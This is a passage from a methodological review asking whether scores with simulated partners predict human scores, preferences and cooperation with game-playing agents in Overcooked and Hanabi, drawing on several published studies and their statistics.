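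The proxy also exposed some of the faults that people ran into. On Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people use both, so an agent would stand waiting for a soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. On Coordination Ring, these agents usually moved in only one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with a human partner until the person gave way.

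Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gaps were smaller with people because people adapt to inflexible agents. On Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup always takes the same route to the serving area, even if someone is standing in the way. A person can notice this and move, but a clone can't because it has no memory.

Another possible explanation is that the simulated test favoured the winning agent. Its training partner and the proxy were both clones, built in the same way from recordings of the same kind of game. Carroll and colleagues accept that the training partner probably resembled the proxy more than it resembled a real person.

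The simulated and human results also come from different agents. After the user study, the researchers found better training settings and updated the simulated results, but they did not repeat the user study. If the new settings helped the winning agent most, they widened the gap in the simulated results but not in the human results. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference between the two gaps came from people adapting.

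Strouse and colleagues used three groups of simulated partners: a human proxy, 60 self-play agents with different designs and levels of training, and the untrained agents among those 60. Fictitious co-play scored highest with all three groups and with people. With the proxy, it even beat the only agent that had trained with a behaviour-cloned model. This time the test favoured the losing agent, so its agreement with the human result is more convincing than in the earlier study.

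The rest of the order is harder to check because two methods scored almost the same with human partners. Fictitious co-play's lead was 7.8 standard errors over training with a behaviour-cloned model, 8.2 over population play and 12.3 over self-play. Training with a behaviour-cloned model and population play were therefore only about 0.4 standard errors apart, too close to confirm or contradict any order between them in simulation. Self-play scored below the agent trained with a behaviour-cloned model, both with the proxy and with people.

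Fictitious co-play's advantage on individual layouts was also less clear with human partners. In simulation, it beat every main rival on every layout with every group of partners, while with people it did about as well as the others or better on each layout.

Strouse and colleagues also relied on simulated scores for choices they could not check in the human study. With the proxy as its partner, fictitious co-play averaged 8.4 deliveries when its training population came from 4 self-play runs, 10.6 with 32 runs and 10.8 with 128. They used 32 runs. A version with more varied network designs in the population averaged 9.9, and they did not test it with people. The study therefore cannot show whether people would have preferred a version that scored slightly lower in simulation.

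One of the simulated findings was also tested with people. Removing the partners saved early in training more than halved the score with the proxy, and it also lowered scores with people by a wide margin (t = 14.4). The players' movements suggest why. People often stood still, which self-play and population-play agents had rarely seen a partner do. Fictitious co-play agents had met such partners in training, and they kept moving more than the others did on every layout except Forced Coordination. Although untrained agents are crude stand-ins for people, training with them seems to have prepared the fictitious co-play agents for human beginners who stand still.

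### Five methods ranked by people and three kinds of program

The most direct comparison of rankings comes from *ZSC-Eval*. Wang and colleagues (2023) recruited 152 people aged 18 to 35 through a university platform and kept the data of 145. Each person played one game with each of seven agents on Coordination Ring and one with each on Counter Circuit, with the layouts and agents in random order. The researchers compared the rankings of five methods, including ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play. The other three are:

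- MEP, which resembles fictitious co-play but rewards the training partners for behaving in varied ways.
- HSP, which gives some training partners extra rewards for particular habits.
- COLE, which keeps adding agents to its population to deal with partners that its existing agents work badly with.

Wang and colleagues used three kinds of simulated partners: partners chosen because they require different responses, a human proxy, and a set of trained self-play agents. This table shows their ranks for the methods, with 1 as the best. They calculated the rank correlations across all five methods, and the last column repeats the calculation without the self-play method.

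| Partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious co-play | COLE | Self-play | Rank correlation with people | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring** | | | | | | | |
| People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| **Counter Circuit** | | | | | | | |
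| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

On Coordination Ring, the agent that ranked first with people also ranked first with all three kinds of simulated partner. On Counter Circuit, this was true only with the ZSC-Eval partners. MEP ranked first with the proxy but third with people, and COLE ranked first with the self-play agents but fourth with people.

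The ZSC-Eval partners also reproduced the full order on Counter Circuit. With five methods, this would happen by chance only once in 120 tries. This match is the best evidence so far that simulated scores can rank methods as people do, but it doesn't show whether the scores, or the gaps between them, are also similar.

Part of this agreement arises because ordinary self-play came last every time. When it is excluded, leaving four methods, the proxy's correlation on Counter Circuit falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and the ranking by self-play agents is almost the reverse of the human ranking.

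It is less clear that the ZSC-Eval partners are better than the proxy. The two gave identical rankings on Coordination Ring, and on Counter Circuit they differed only in that HSP and MEP swapped places. The ZSC-Eval test may also favour HSP, which builds its training partners in much the same way as Wang and colleagues build their test partners. People did put HSP first on Counter Circuit, as the ZSC-Eval partners had, but one correct placement is not enough to show that the test is fair to HSP. On Coordination Ring, the ZSC-Eval partners ranked HSP one place too high.

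Some of the disagreements may only be noise in the human scores. Each agent played 145 games on each layout. With the standard deviations invented for the earlier power calculation, the standard error of the difference between two agents would be about 5 points. If two agents were really 5 points apart, their scores with human partners would put them in the wrong order 16% of the time. Noise could easily explain why fictitious co-play and HSP swapped places on Coordination Ring. It is a much less plausible explanation for COLE's fall from first to fourth on Counter Circuit, unless the true scores of all four methods were very close.

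Self-play test partners resemble the partners that population methods train with, but that resemblance doesn't explain this ranking. It should have helped fictitious co-play, which trains with self-play agents, yet COLE ranked first with the test partners on Counter Circuit.

### A large difference that the proxy missed

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people recruited through Prolific, mainly to test GAMMA, their generative model of partners. The games used Counter Circuit and a new layout, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish.

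The GAMMA paper compared two versions of an agent for each of three existing methods: fictitious co-play, MEP, and CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues. One version trained directly with the method's population, and the other trained with partners GAMMA had generated from that population. With the proxy, the GAMMA version did as well or better on all six layouts, and the gains were largest on the two layouts later used with people. With people, the GAMMA version scored higher in all six comparisons, five of them significant, so the proxy predicted the direction of these differences well.

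The table gives average scores with people, rounded to whole points. The appendix also includes an earlier set of human results for six of the same methods, but Liang and colleagues label that set outdated.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Counter Circuit, earlier | Multi-strategy Counter | Multi-strategy Counter, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA adapted to human games | 91 | – | 93 | – |
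| GAMMA from MEP | 81 | – | 88 | – |
| MEP | 76 | – | 64 | – |
| GAMMA from CoMeDi | 72 | 78 | 35 | 32 |
| GAMMA from human games only | 60 | 72 | 78 | 96 |
| GAMMA from fictitious co-play | 58 | 78 | 65 | 74 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 70 | 27 | 32 |
| Behaviour-cloned model | 54 | 62 | 85 | 98 |
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 32 | 34 | 44 |

The proxy failed to predict human results for two agents that both used human games. One trained with a behaviour-cloned model, and the other trained with GAMMA partners based on an MEP population and then adapted to human games. On Counter Circuit, the adapted agent learned faster with the proxy but did not reach a higher final score. With people, it averaged 91 points on that layout while the other agent averaged 54, a gap of almost two soups per game. Final scores with the proxy therefore gave no reason to prefer the agent that did much better with people.

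On Multi-strategy Counter, the adapted agent led by only 8 points with people, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.43). The same proxy method was therefore roughly right on one layout and badly wrong on the other. Held-out self-play agents predicted the human result better than the proxy here, correctly favouring the adapted agent. They predicted worse than the proxy in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so neither kind of partner is reliably the better predictor.

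The smallest published p-value is about 10⁻¹¹³, which suggests that Liang and colleagues used a sample size larger than the number of games, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap on Counter Circuit is still too large to dismiss as noise. If only 40 people had played there, the invented standard deviations would give a standard error of about 11 points for a comparison of two methods with five instances each, and the gap would be more than three times that standard error.

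In the earlier tests, simulated partners could have ruled out one version of GAMMA before anyone played with it. The researchers tried two ways of adapting GAMMA to human games, adjusting either the whole model or only the part that chooses the partner's actions. With people, adjusting the whole model gave 92 points on Counter Circuit but only 34 on Multi-strategy Counter, while adjusting only the one part gave 83 and 104. The version with the whole model adjusted had also done poorly with simulated partners.

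Chaudhary and colleagues used simulated partners to look for an agent's weaknesses during training. Their program searches for GAMMA partners with high regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. If a partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent, the regret is 60. A partner that scores nothing with anyone has a regret of zero, so the search does not favor it. The search also can't alter the GAMMA model, which makes partners that sabotage the game hard to produce.

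Chaudhary and colleagues report that their method did better with people than five earlier methods, although on Counter Circuit it did not differ significantly from two of them. This suggests that training with difficult simulated partners can help an agent play with people. It doesn't show that scores with those partners would rank other agents in the same order as scores with people.

### Six methods with 73 people

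Zhang and colleagues compared their new method, CECP, with five others by testing the trained agents in cross-play, with a human proxy and with people. CECP first trains a population of agents by self-play in constantly changing kitchens. A new agent then trains with that population in changing kitchens and also learns to predict what happens next in the game. The other methods were fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, the changing-kitchens method of Jha and colleagues, and PACE, which rewards an agent for working out which partner it is playing with.

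CECP had the highest average cross-play score on the five standard layouts, even though it had never trained on them and fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained separately on each one. CECP also scored highest with the proxy. Each of the 73 people then played one game with each method on either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and CECP scored significantly higher than each of the other five methods. If simulated scores were unrelated to human scores, the method that ranked first in simulation would still have a one-in-six chance of ranking first with people.

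The order of the other five methods would be a better test, but the human study is too small to establish it if the methods are close. With the invented standard deviations, 73 people and eight instances of each method, the standard error of a difference is about 9 points. Two methods whose true scores differ by 5 points would finish in the wrong order 28% of the time. With ten pairs to order, even a perfect simulated ranking could easily disagree with the human one on at least one pair. The main simulated averages also cover five layouts, while the human averages cover only two, so the comparison should use the simulated scores for those two.

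One simulated measure would have picked the wrong method. Zhang and colleagues calculated how differently the agents in each training population act in the same situation. Researchers often try to make these populations varied, on the theory that varied partners prepare an agent for people. On this measure, which is 0 if all the agents behave identically, the populations scored as follows:

| Layout | CECP | Fictitious co-play | MEP | CoMeDi |
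|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.493 |

CECP had the least varied population on both layouts that people played, yet it scored highest with human partners. Measuring a population's variety therefore can't replace testing the agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, though, because CECP also differs from the others in its changing kitchens and its prediction task.

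The agreement between simulated and human winners in published studies probably makes simulated scores look more reliable than they are. Carroll and colleagues, Strouse and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each proposed the method that won both in simulation and with people. Researchers whose method wins in simulation but loses with people have a good reason to change it before they publish, or not to publish at all. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, although they had an interest in showing that results with their new test partners matched results with people.

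### Hanabi and the lunar lander

In the Hanabi contest at Johns Hopkins, the off-belief learning agent averaged about 12.5 points with people, about 4 fewer than the winner, Cyclone. Off-belief learning should do well in cross-play because separate runs should play alike, and an off-belief agent averaged 21.0 points with the two-player proxies in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. A good score with other programs, even human-like ones, may therefore not predict the score with a particular group of people.

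However, this comparison is not a fair test of the proxies, because they imitate players who share a written set of conventions, and the people in the contest may not have known those conventions. The two off-belief agents may also have differed in their training, and the two tests may have scored lost games differently. A proper test would have the same agent play with the proxies and with the people whose games the proxies imitate.

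The lunar-lander study by Simmons and colleagues can't yet add to this evidence because their paper has no scores for teams that include a person.

### How well human scores predict other human scores

Simulated scores can't be expected to predict human scores better than a second human study would. The two sets of results from Liang and colleagues give a rough idea of how well one round of human testing predicts another. Six methods appear in both sets, and on each layout their rankings differ only by a swap between two adjacent methods, a rank correlation of 0.94. Some of the same people or agents may have been involved both times, which would inflate the agreement.

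The scores agreed less well than the order of the agents. In the later results, scores averaged about 11 points lower on Counter Circuit and 9 points lower on Multi-strategy Counter. The agent trained with GAMMA partners from fictitious co-play scored 20 points lower on Counter Circuit. One human study may therefore fail to predict another's scores, although it gets the order nearly right. Rejecting a simulation just because its scores are too high or too low would be unreasonable.

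Human scores on one layout poorly predicted those on the other. In the later results, the rank correlation between the layouts was only 0.14 for those six methods and 0.58 for all nine. The agent trained with a behaviour-cloned model came eighth on Counter Circuit and third on Multi-strategy Counter. CoMeDi, whose agents never learned to use tomatoes, fell from seventh to last. If human scores on one layout don't predict the ranking on another, scores with simulated partners on the first layout shouldn't be expected to either.

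Results from different laboratories can also conflict. In tests with human partners on Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues ranked fictitious co-play above MEP, while Liang and colleagues found that MEP scored 50 points higher. Strouse and colleagues found that fictitious co-play did at least as well as training with a behaviour-cloned model on every layout, but Liang and colleagues found that it scored 27 points lower on Counter Circuit and 51 points lower on Multi-strategy Counter.

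One reason may be the size of the training population. Liang and colleagues built theirs from 8 self-play runs, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. But when Strouse and colleagues tried 8 runs, the score with their proxy fell only from 10.6 deliveries to 9.1. Differences in the code, the networks or the information the agents receive probably matter more, unless population size has a much larger effect with human partners than with the proxy.

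Implementations of the same method, such as fictitious co-play, can differ greatly in quality. A simulated score is therefore evidence about the implementation tested, and that implementation's human score may not hold for another group's version.

### Explaining the mismatches

The best-supported explanation is that human proxies are weak on some layouts. Most of Carroll and colleagues' clones matched average people on Coordination Ring but not on Counter Circuit, and Strouse and colleagues found the same pattern with clones made from their own recordings. The proxy used by Wang and colleagues ranked methods fairly well on Coordination Ring and poorly on Counter Circuit. In Liang and colleagues' study, the proxy also missed the large difference on Counter Circuit.

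A poor behaviour-cloned model of people can distort both training and testing. An agent trained with one learns to expect the wrong behaviour. If the proxy used for testing has similar faults, the test may miss the agent's mistakes, because the proxy behaves roughly as the agent expects. This is consistent with the results for the agent trained with a behaviour-cloned model, which did reasonably well with the proxy on Counter Circuit but badly with people. A simple precaution is to have the proxy play with a copy of itself on each layout, and to treat its results with caution where it scores far below human pairs. A proxy that passes this check may still not respond to agents as people do.

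Human adaptation is a plausible explanation for why the gaps shrank, though it is harder to demonstrate. Carroll and colleagues saw people work around stubborn agents. But McDonald and Gonzalez found no clear improvement in human-AI teams over 20 games on Cramped Room, where some of that adaptation supposedly happened. People may adapt within the first minute, in which case later games would show little change.

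Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose over the session, and cite this as evidence that people adapt to the agents. Their participants played with a different agent in each game, so much of the rise probably came from learning Overcooked. Learning the game raises scores with every agent and doesn't necessarily change how the agents rank. Adaptation changes the ranking only if people learn to work around some agents more easily than others.

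Participants' skill can also change which partners they score highest with. In Hanabi, experts scored higher with a human expert than with either AI agent, while beginners scored higher with either agent than with the human expert. In Overcooked, about half of Liang and colleagues' participants called themselves novices at the game, and 70 of the 145 people in Wang and colleagues' study had played it before.

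Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that partners saved at different stages of training capture some of this variation. They trained a simple classifier to predict from CECP's internal state whether its simulated partner came from early, middle or late in training. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The result supports testing agents separately with weak and strong simulated partners, although the match was loose and experience isn't the same as skill.

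Noise in the human scores probably explains many swaps in rank between neighbouring methods, especially when each method has only a few dozen games per layout. It can't easily explain the 37-point gap that the proxy missed, or why COLE ranked first on Counter Circuit with self-play partners. The simulated partners are the more likely cause of mismatches that large.

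## Whether simulated scores predict preference and real cooperation

A team's score measures how much soup it made, but not who did the work or whether the person would want the same partner again. Suppose someone delivers 5 soups with each of two agents. The first carries everything itself and treats the person as an obstacle, while the second picks up the onions the person leaves on the counter. The scores are equal, but only the second agent cooperated, and most people would probably rather play with it. A simulated score that predicts team scores with people may therefore fail to predict cooperation or preference.

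### Similar scores, different preferences

Strouse and colleagues found that the number of soups teams delivered did not differ significantly between population-play agents and agents trained with a behaviour-cloned human model. But when people compared the partners directly, they preferred the agents trained with the human model (p = 0.003). So even a simulation that predicted the human scores perfectly would have given little reason to favour either method.

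Fictitious co-play had the best score, and people also preferred it to all the other methods. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got stuck until the person moved. In the recordings, fictitious co-play agents used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while all the other agents strongly favoured one pot. This may help explain why people liked fictitious co-play, but not why they preferred the agents trained with a human model to population play, because both favoured one pot.

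### Eight Hanabi agents and 241 people

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), an earlier study by Siu's group, compared learned agents with agents that follow rules written by a programmer. Siu and colleagues later wrote that an other-play agent that scored well with other programs got poor ratings from people, and that a higher team score did not bring a higher rating. The study left open whether people would prefer any learned agent to a rule-based one.

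The 2025 study tested eight agents with 241 people. RandomBot chose any legal move at random, and HolmesBot and SmartBot followed written rules. The other five were trained with reinforcement learning: one by other-play, one by Any-Play, which resembles fictitious co-play, and three by one, two or four rounds of off-belief learning. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers discarded the first game with each agent.

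After each block of four games, participants rated the agent on eight statements. Siu and colleagues added up the answers to six of them, which covered teamwork, trust, predictability, how well the person and the agent understood each other, and how the team would do in future. They report the total as a teamwork rating from 0 to 35, although the sum of six answers on a seven-point scale would normally span 36 points.

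RandomBot got the lowest ratings, and off-belief agents got some of the highest. SmartBot and the other-play agent received about the same ratings. People can therefore prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one, which answers the question from 2021.

The researchers also had the programs play each other, with 125 games for each pairing, and measured how each one behaved. They then correlated these measures with the teamwork ratings:

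| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

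RandomBot averaged 1.2 points in self-play, and every other agent averaged more than 20. The correlations for all eight agents therefore mostly show that people dislike a partner that plays at random, so the last column is more useful.

Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other programs predicts its rating better than its average score with people does. They also conclude that some measures of behaviour predict ratings at least as well as scores do.

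### What seven agents can show

The study's p-values correspond to about 480 ratings (two from each person), or about 410 without RandomBot. But each simulated measure has only one value per agent. Excluding RandomBot leaves seven values per measure, and only five for same-method cross-play, which the researchers could calculate only for learned agents.

Correlations with single ratings also look small because people disagree about the same agent. For a measure with one value per agent,

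correlation with single ratings = correlation with agents' average ratings × √(share of rating variation that lies between agents)

The study's best predictor measured how closely one player's move depends on the partner's previous move. Its correlation with ratings reached 0.33 with a curved fit, so differences between agents must account for at least 0.33², or 11%, of the variation in ratings. Dividing each predictor's correlation by 0.33 gives the upper limit on its correlation with the agents' average ratings. These limits are about 0.51 for self-play, 0.14 for cross-play with other methods, and 0.91 for variety of actions.

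With seven agents, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.51, and from 0.5 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.91. These intervals overlap, so the study can't establish that variety predicts ratings better than self-play scores do. The researchers also tried ten simulated measures, and the best of ten will look good partly by luck. A fairer significance test would shuffle the seven values of a measure among the agents many times and count how often a shuffle produces a correlation as strong as the real one.

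The comparison with the human-AI score has a different problem, because the simulated measures are averages over many games, while the human-AI score comes from one team's few counted games. Suppose agents account for 12% of the variation in ratings and 25% of the variation in team scores, and that agents' average human scores predict their average ratings perfectly. If the remaining variation in ratings is unrelated to the remaining variation in team scores, single-team scores would correlate with ratings at only √(0.12 × 0.25), or 0.17. A simulated average that also predicted agents' average ratings perfectly would correlate with individual ratings at √0.12, or 0.35.

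The reported 0.20 is therefore compatible with average human scores predicting average ratings very well. To compare the two kinds of score fairly, the researchers would first have to average the human scores for each agent. Even in the published figures, only same-method cross-play correlates with ratings more strongly than the human-AI score does once RandomBot is excluded, and its correlation covers five agents instead of seven.

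Two of the findings are better supported. Score and rating are only weakly related for single teams, a result based on hundreds of teams. A person's opinion of a partner also clearly depends on much besides the points they just scored together.

The study also found that people did not always prefer the agent with the higher cross-play score. The other-play and Any-Play agents had the best cross-play scores with other methods, 16.4 and 16.1, while the off-belief agents scored 12.5 to 14.8. But people rated the off-belief agents markedly higher and also scored higher with them. Timing is unlikely to explain this. The other-play agent joined the study late and so met later recruits, but one of the off-belief agents also joined late, and Any-Play did not.

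A counterexample doesn't show how often cross-play scores mislead. Siu and colleagues warn that these scores depend heavily on which programs are in the pool, and that a different pool could have given a stronger or weaker correlation.

### Varied actions and visibly bad moves

The researchers measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p(action) × ln p(action)

Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colours or five numbers. H is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action and about 3.0 for one that takes all 20 equally often. Among the agents other than RandomBot, H ranged from 2.56 for HolmesBot to 2.82 for one of the off-belief agents.

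The three off-belief agents had the three highest values among these seven, so the correlation may mainly show that people liked off-belief learning. RandomBot had the most variety of all, 2.91, and the lowest rating. An agent trained to maximise variety alone would play like RandomBot. Siu and colleagues also doubt that the result applies to other tasks, since people may want a repetitive, predictable partner in settings such as a factory.

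Visibly bad moves are a more plausible cause of low ratings. A person can see the agent's cards and remembers the hints it has received, so they can easily tell when it discards a card it should know is playable. In the study's regression without RandomBot, ratings fall by 9 points for each additional percentage point of such discards. But no agent except RandomBot made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of its turns, so a full percentage point is about twice the range the regression covers.

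The correlation between ratings and playing a card known to be unplayable is even less stable. It is 0.06 without RandomBot and −0.16 without either RandomBot or HolmesBot. The researchers had reason to doubt HolmesBot's figure, because its games end so early that it rarely has enough information to know a card is unplayable. But the correlation is still weak evidence, because its sign depends on whether that one agent is included.

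The study has better evidence from individual moves. Participants could press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", and the researchers gave no examples of what should count. In 43% of the presses that came after the agent played a card, the agent had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the presses that came after a discard, it had enough information to tell that the card was playable. In simulated games, most agents made each of these mistakes on at most about 1% of turns.

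People therefore notice these mistakes, but the study doesn't report how common they were in the human games, so we can't tell how much they raise the chance of a complaint. Counting them in simulation takes almost no effort and could rule out some bad partners before anyone plays with them. The count can't rank agents that hardly ever make these mistakes, and most of the complaints about discards had some other cause.

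### Counting useful handovers

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, researchers at Arizona State University tried to measure cooperation directly from recordings of Overcooked games. They described each action by what must be true before it and what it changes. If one cook places an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, their actions are interdependent, because the first action makes "onion on counter" true and the second requires it to be true.

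The researchers count such a handover as constructive if the object ends up contributing to a delivered soup and doesn't go in a circle. This means the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Passing an onion back and forth, for example, doesn't count.

After a pilot with five people, 31 people took part in the main study. Each played 16 one-minute rounds with agents trained with four methods: COLE, MEP, HSP and fictitious co-play. The layouts were Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either can. An ignored offer is an object that the person puts down and the agent never uses.

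| Method | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Across games, the correlation between constructive handovers and the score was 0.81 on Forced Coordination but only 0.19 on Counter Circuit. The researchers conclude that the score reliably indicates cooperation when the task requires it, but not when one player can do everything.

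The first part of that conclusion follows almost directly from the scoring. On Forced Coordination, each soup earns 20 points and requires four handovers across the counter, three for onions and one for a dish. A score of 57 therefore implies about 11.4 handovers, which is exactly the figure for COLE, and the other three methods are within 2% of the number their scores imply. Counting handovers adds almost no information beyond the score on this layout.

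On Counter Circuit, the measure does add information. Teams with COLE made nearly four soups per round but only about one constructive handover for every two soups, so the two cooks mostly worked separately. However, two cooks who divide the kitchen and stay out of each other's way are still cooperating, and the measure doesn't count this as cooperation. The measured share of ignored offers may also be too high, because people sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands.

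Two agents with the same simulated score can work in very different ways. When each was paired with a copy of itself on Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP made 1.8.

Handover counts in simulation might also predict cooperation with people better than simulated scores do. With a human proxy on Counter Circuit, HSP scored 160, MEP 140, and COLE and fictitious co-play 100 each. People made the most constructive handovers with COLE, even though it tied for the lowest simulated score. COLE also had the most handovers with the proxy, and MEP the fewest, which matches the human results.

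This agreement is only weak evidence, because it covers just four methods and MEP was barely behind fictitious co-play with people. It also weakens if we count handovers per soup, because COLE then falls to third with people but stays first with the proxy. MEP's published handover counts with the proxy are identical to its self-play counts on both layouts, which may be a copying error.

A more direct test uses a scripted partner that keeps placing onions on the counter in Counter Circuit for the agent to collect. COLE made only 0.6 constructive handovers, while two cooks who both followed this plan would have made 4.4 in COLE's comparison. HSP and fictitious co-play made none, and their teams delivered no soup. The test needs no human participants, and it exposes a fault that people also encountered, at least with fictitious co-play, which ignored 98% of their offers.

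In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added 0.3 times the handover measure to the reward in training. Agents trained with fictitious co-play, MEP and HSP then made more constructive handovers, and their task scores stayed about the same. The experiment doesn't show that people would prefer these agents. An agent trained with this reward could learn to hand over onions even when carrying them itself would be quicker.

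### Who delivers the dishes

A simpler way to describe cooperation is to count how often each player completes a particular job, as McDonald and Gonzalez did with deliveries. In their human-AI teams, people delivered a growing share of the soups while the score stayed about level, so the score alone would not have shown the change.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people were more inclined to deliver the finished soup than to put onions in the pot. But delivery is only the last step, so someone who delivers more soups isn't necessarily doing more of the work. If the person makes every delivery while the agent fills the pot, the agent has done most of the fetching. Researchers should therefore count onions, dishes and deliveries separately for each player.

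A change in how the person and the agent divide the work could reflect good or bad cooperation. The person may have settled into a useful role, or may have taken over the only job the agent left free. Simulated partners that don't learn between games can't predict such a change.

### Ratings and direct comparisons

Some people give high ratings to everything. Suppose one participant rates agents A and B at 6 and 5, and another rates B and C at 3 and 2. The averages are 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so the gaps appear to be 2 points each. But each participant saw a difference of only 1 point, and the rest comes from the first participant rating more generously than the second. Siu and colleagues' participants each rated only two of eight agents, so it would have been better to analyse the difference between each person's two ratings.

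Direct comparisons avoid the problem by asking people which of two partners they preferred. Strouse and colleagues asked after every two games, which gave ten answers per person and 1,140 in total, or about 114 for each pair of their five kinds of agent. To turn such answers into a ranking, researchers can give each agent a strength θ and assume that

P(A preferred to B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

In the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer A to B three times out of four, A's strength is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. The standard errors should allow for repeated answers from the same person, as they do for scores. The model assumes a single ranking fits everybody, which may be wrong if beginners and experts want different partners.

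Comparisons don't show whether either partner was any good, because someone can prefer one bad agent to another. It therefore makes sense to collect ratings as well, as Siu and colleagues did. They asked for ratings after each block and, at the end, for a comparison on seven questions, including which agent the person preferred, trusted and understood more. A person's answers can differ between questions. For example, someone may find an agent predictable because it always makes the same mistake, so a total that includes predictability isn't quite a measure of preference.

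### Validated scales

Researchers often write their own questions, which makes studies hard to compare. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires that others can reuse. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how the partner behaved, such as whether it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. People rate each statement on a scale from 1 to 6.

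In one of three studies, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On the cooperativity scale, they rated the person 4.1 on average, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. The learned agent's rating was clearly lower than the other two, but the difference between the person and the rule-based agent was small (p = .021).

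Participants rated their own contribution almost the same with all three partners (4.5, 4.7 and 4.6), so they thought they had cooperated well even when their partner seemed to have cooperated badly. Researchers comparing Hanabi agents should leave the statements about the person's own contribution out of the total or report them separately.

Attig and colleagues report excellent reliability for the cooperativity scale, with an average Cronbach's alpha of .93. For *k* statements,

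α = k/(k − 1) × [1 − (sum of the statements' variances) / (variance of the total)]

Alpha is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. A high alpha doesn't mean that another group of people would rank the same agents in the same order, or that an agent from a second training run would get a similar rating. To check that, researchers have to compare agents' average ratings across separate groups of participants and separate training runs.

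High agreement among the statements can also mean that they all reflect one general impression. Ratings of a human partner's cooperativity correlated at .84 with ratings of that partner's competence. Attig and colleagues say that future studies need to link the scales to objective results such as task performance. Until then, it is unclear how much a low rating reflects poor cooperation rather than a lost game.

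### When to ask

McDonald and Gonzalez gave participants a questionnaire only after all 20 games, so they can't tell whether opinions of the agent changed as people took over more of the deliveries. Asking after every game would show this, but it takes time and can make people answer mechanically. Participants in *Who is Helping Whom?* rated six statements after each of 16 rounds, or 96 ratings each.

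Those answers were close to neutral. On Counter Circuit, people gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner responded to their attempts to work together, although the agents ignored most of their offers. The researchers report that this average is significantly above the midpoint of 3 (p = .0027), but they treat 169 ratings from at most 31 people as independent. If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.4, the p-value rises to about .08. The researchers also don't report whether rounds with more constructive handovers got higher ratings, which would show whether people notice these handovers.

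After the games but before the questionnaire, Attig and colleagues told participants whether each partner had been a person or an AI. This information couldn't affect how people played, but it could have affected their ratings. Revealing each partner's identity after the last question would be safer.

In a study with several agents, a good schedule is to ask participants a few questions after each block, while they still remember the partner, and have them compare neighbouring blocks. At the end, researchers could also let participants choose a partner for one more game with a bonus for good play. The bonus would give the choice consequences, but some people would pick the partner they expect to earn more with, not the one they like better.
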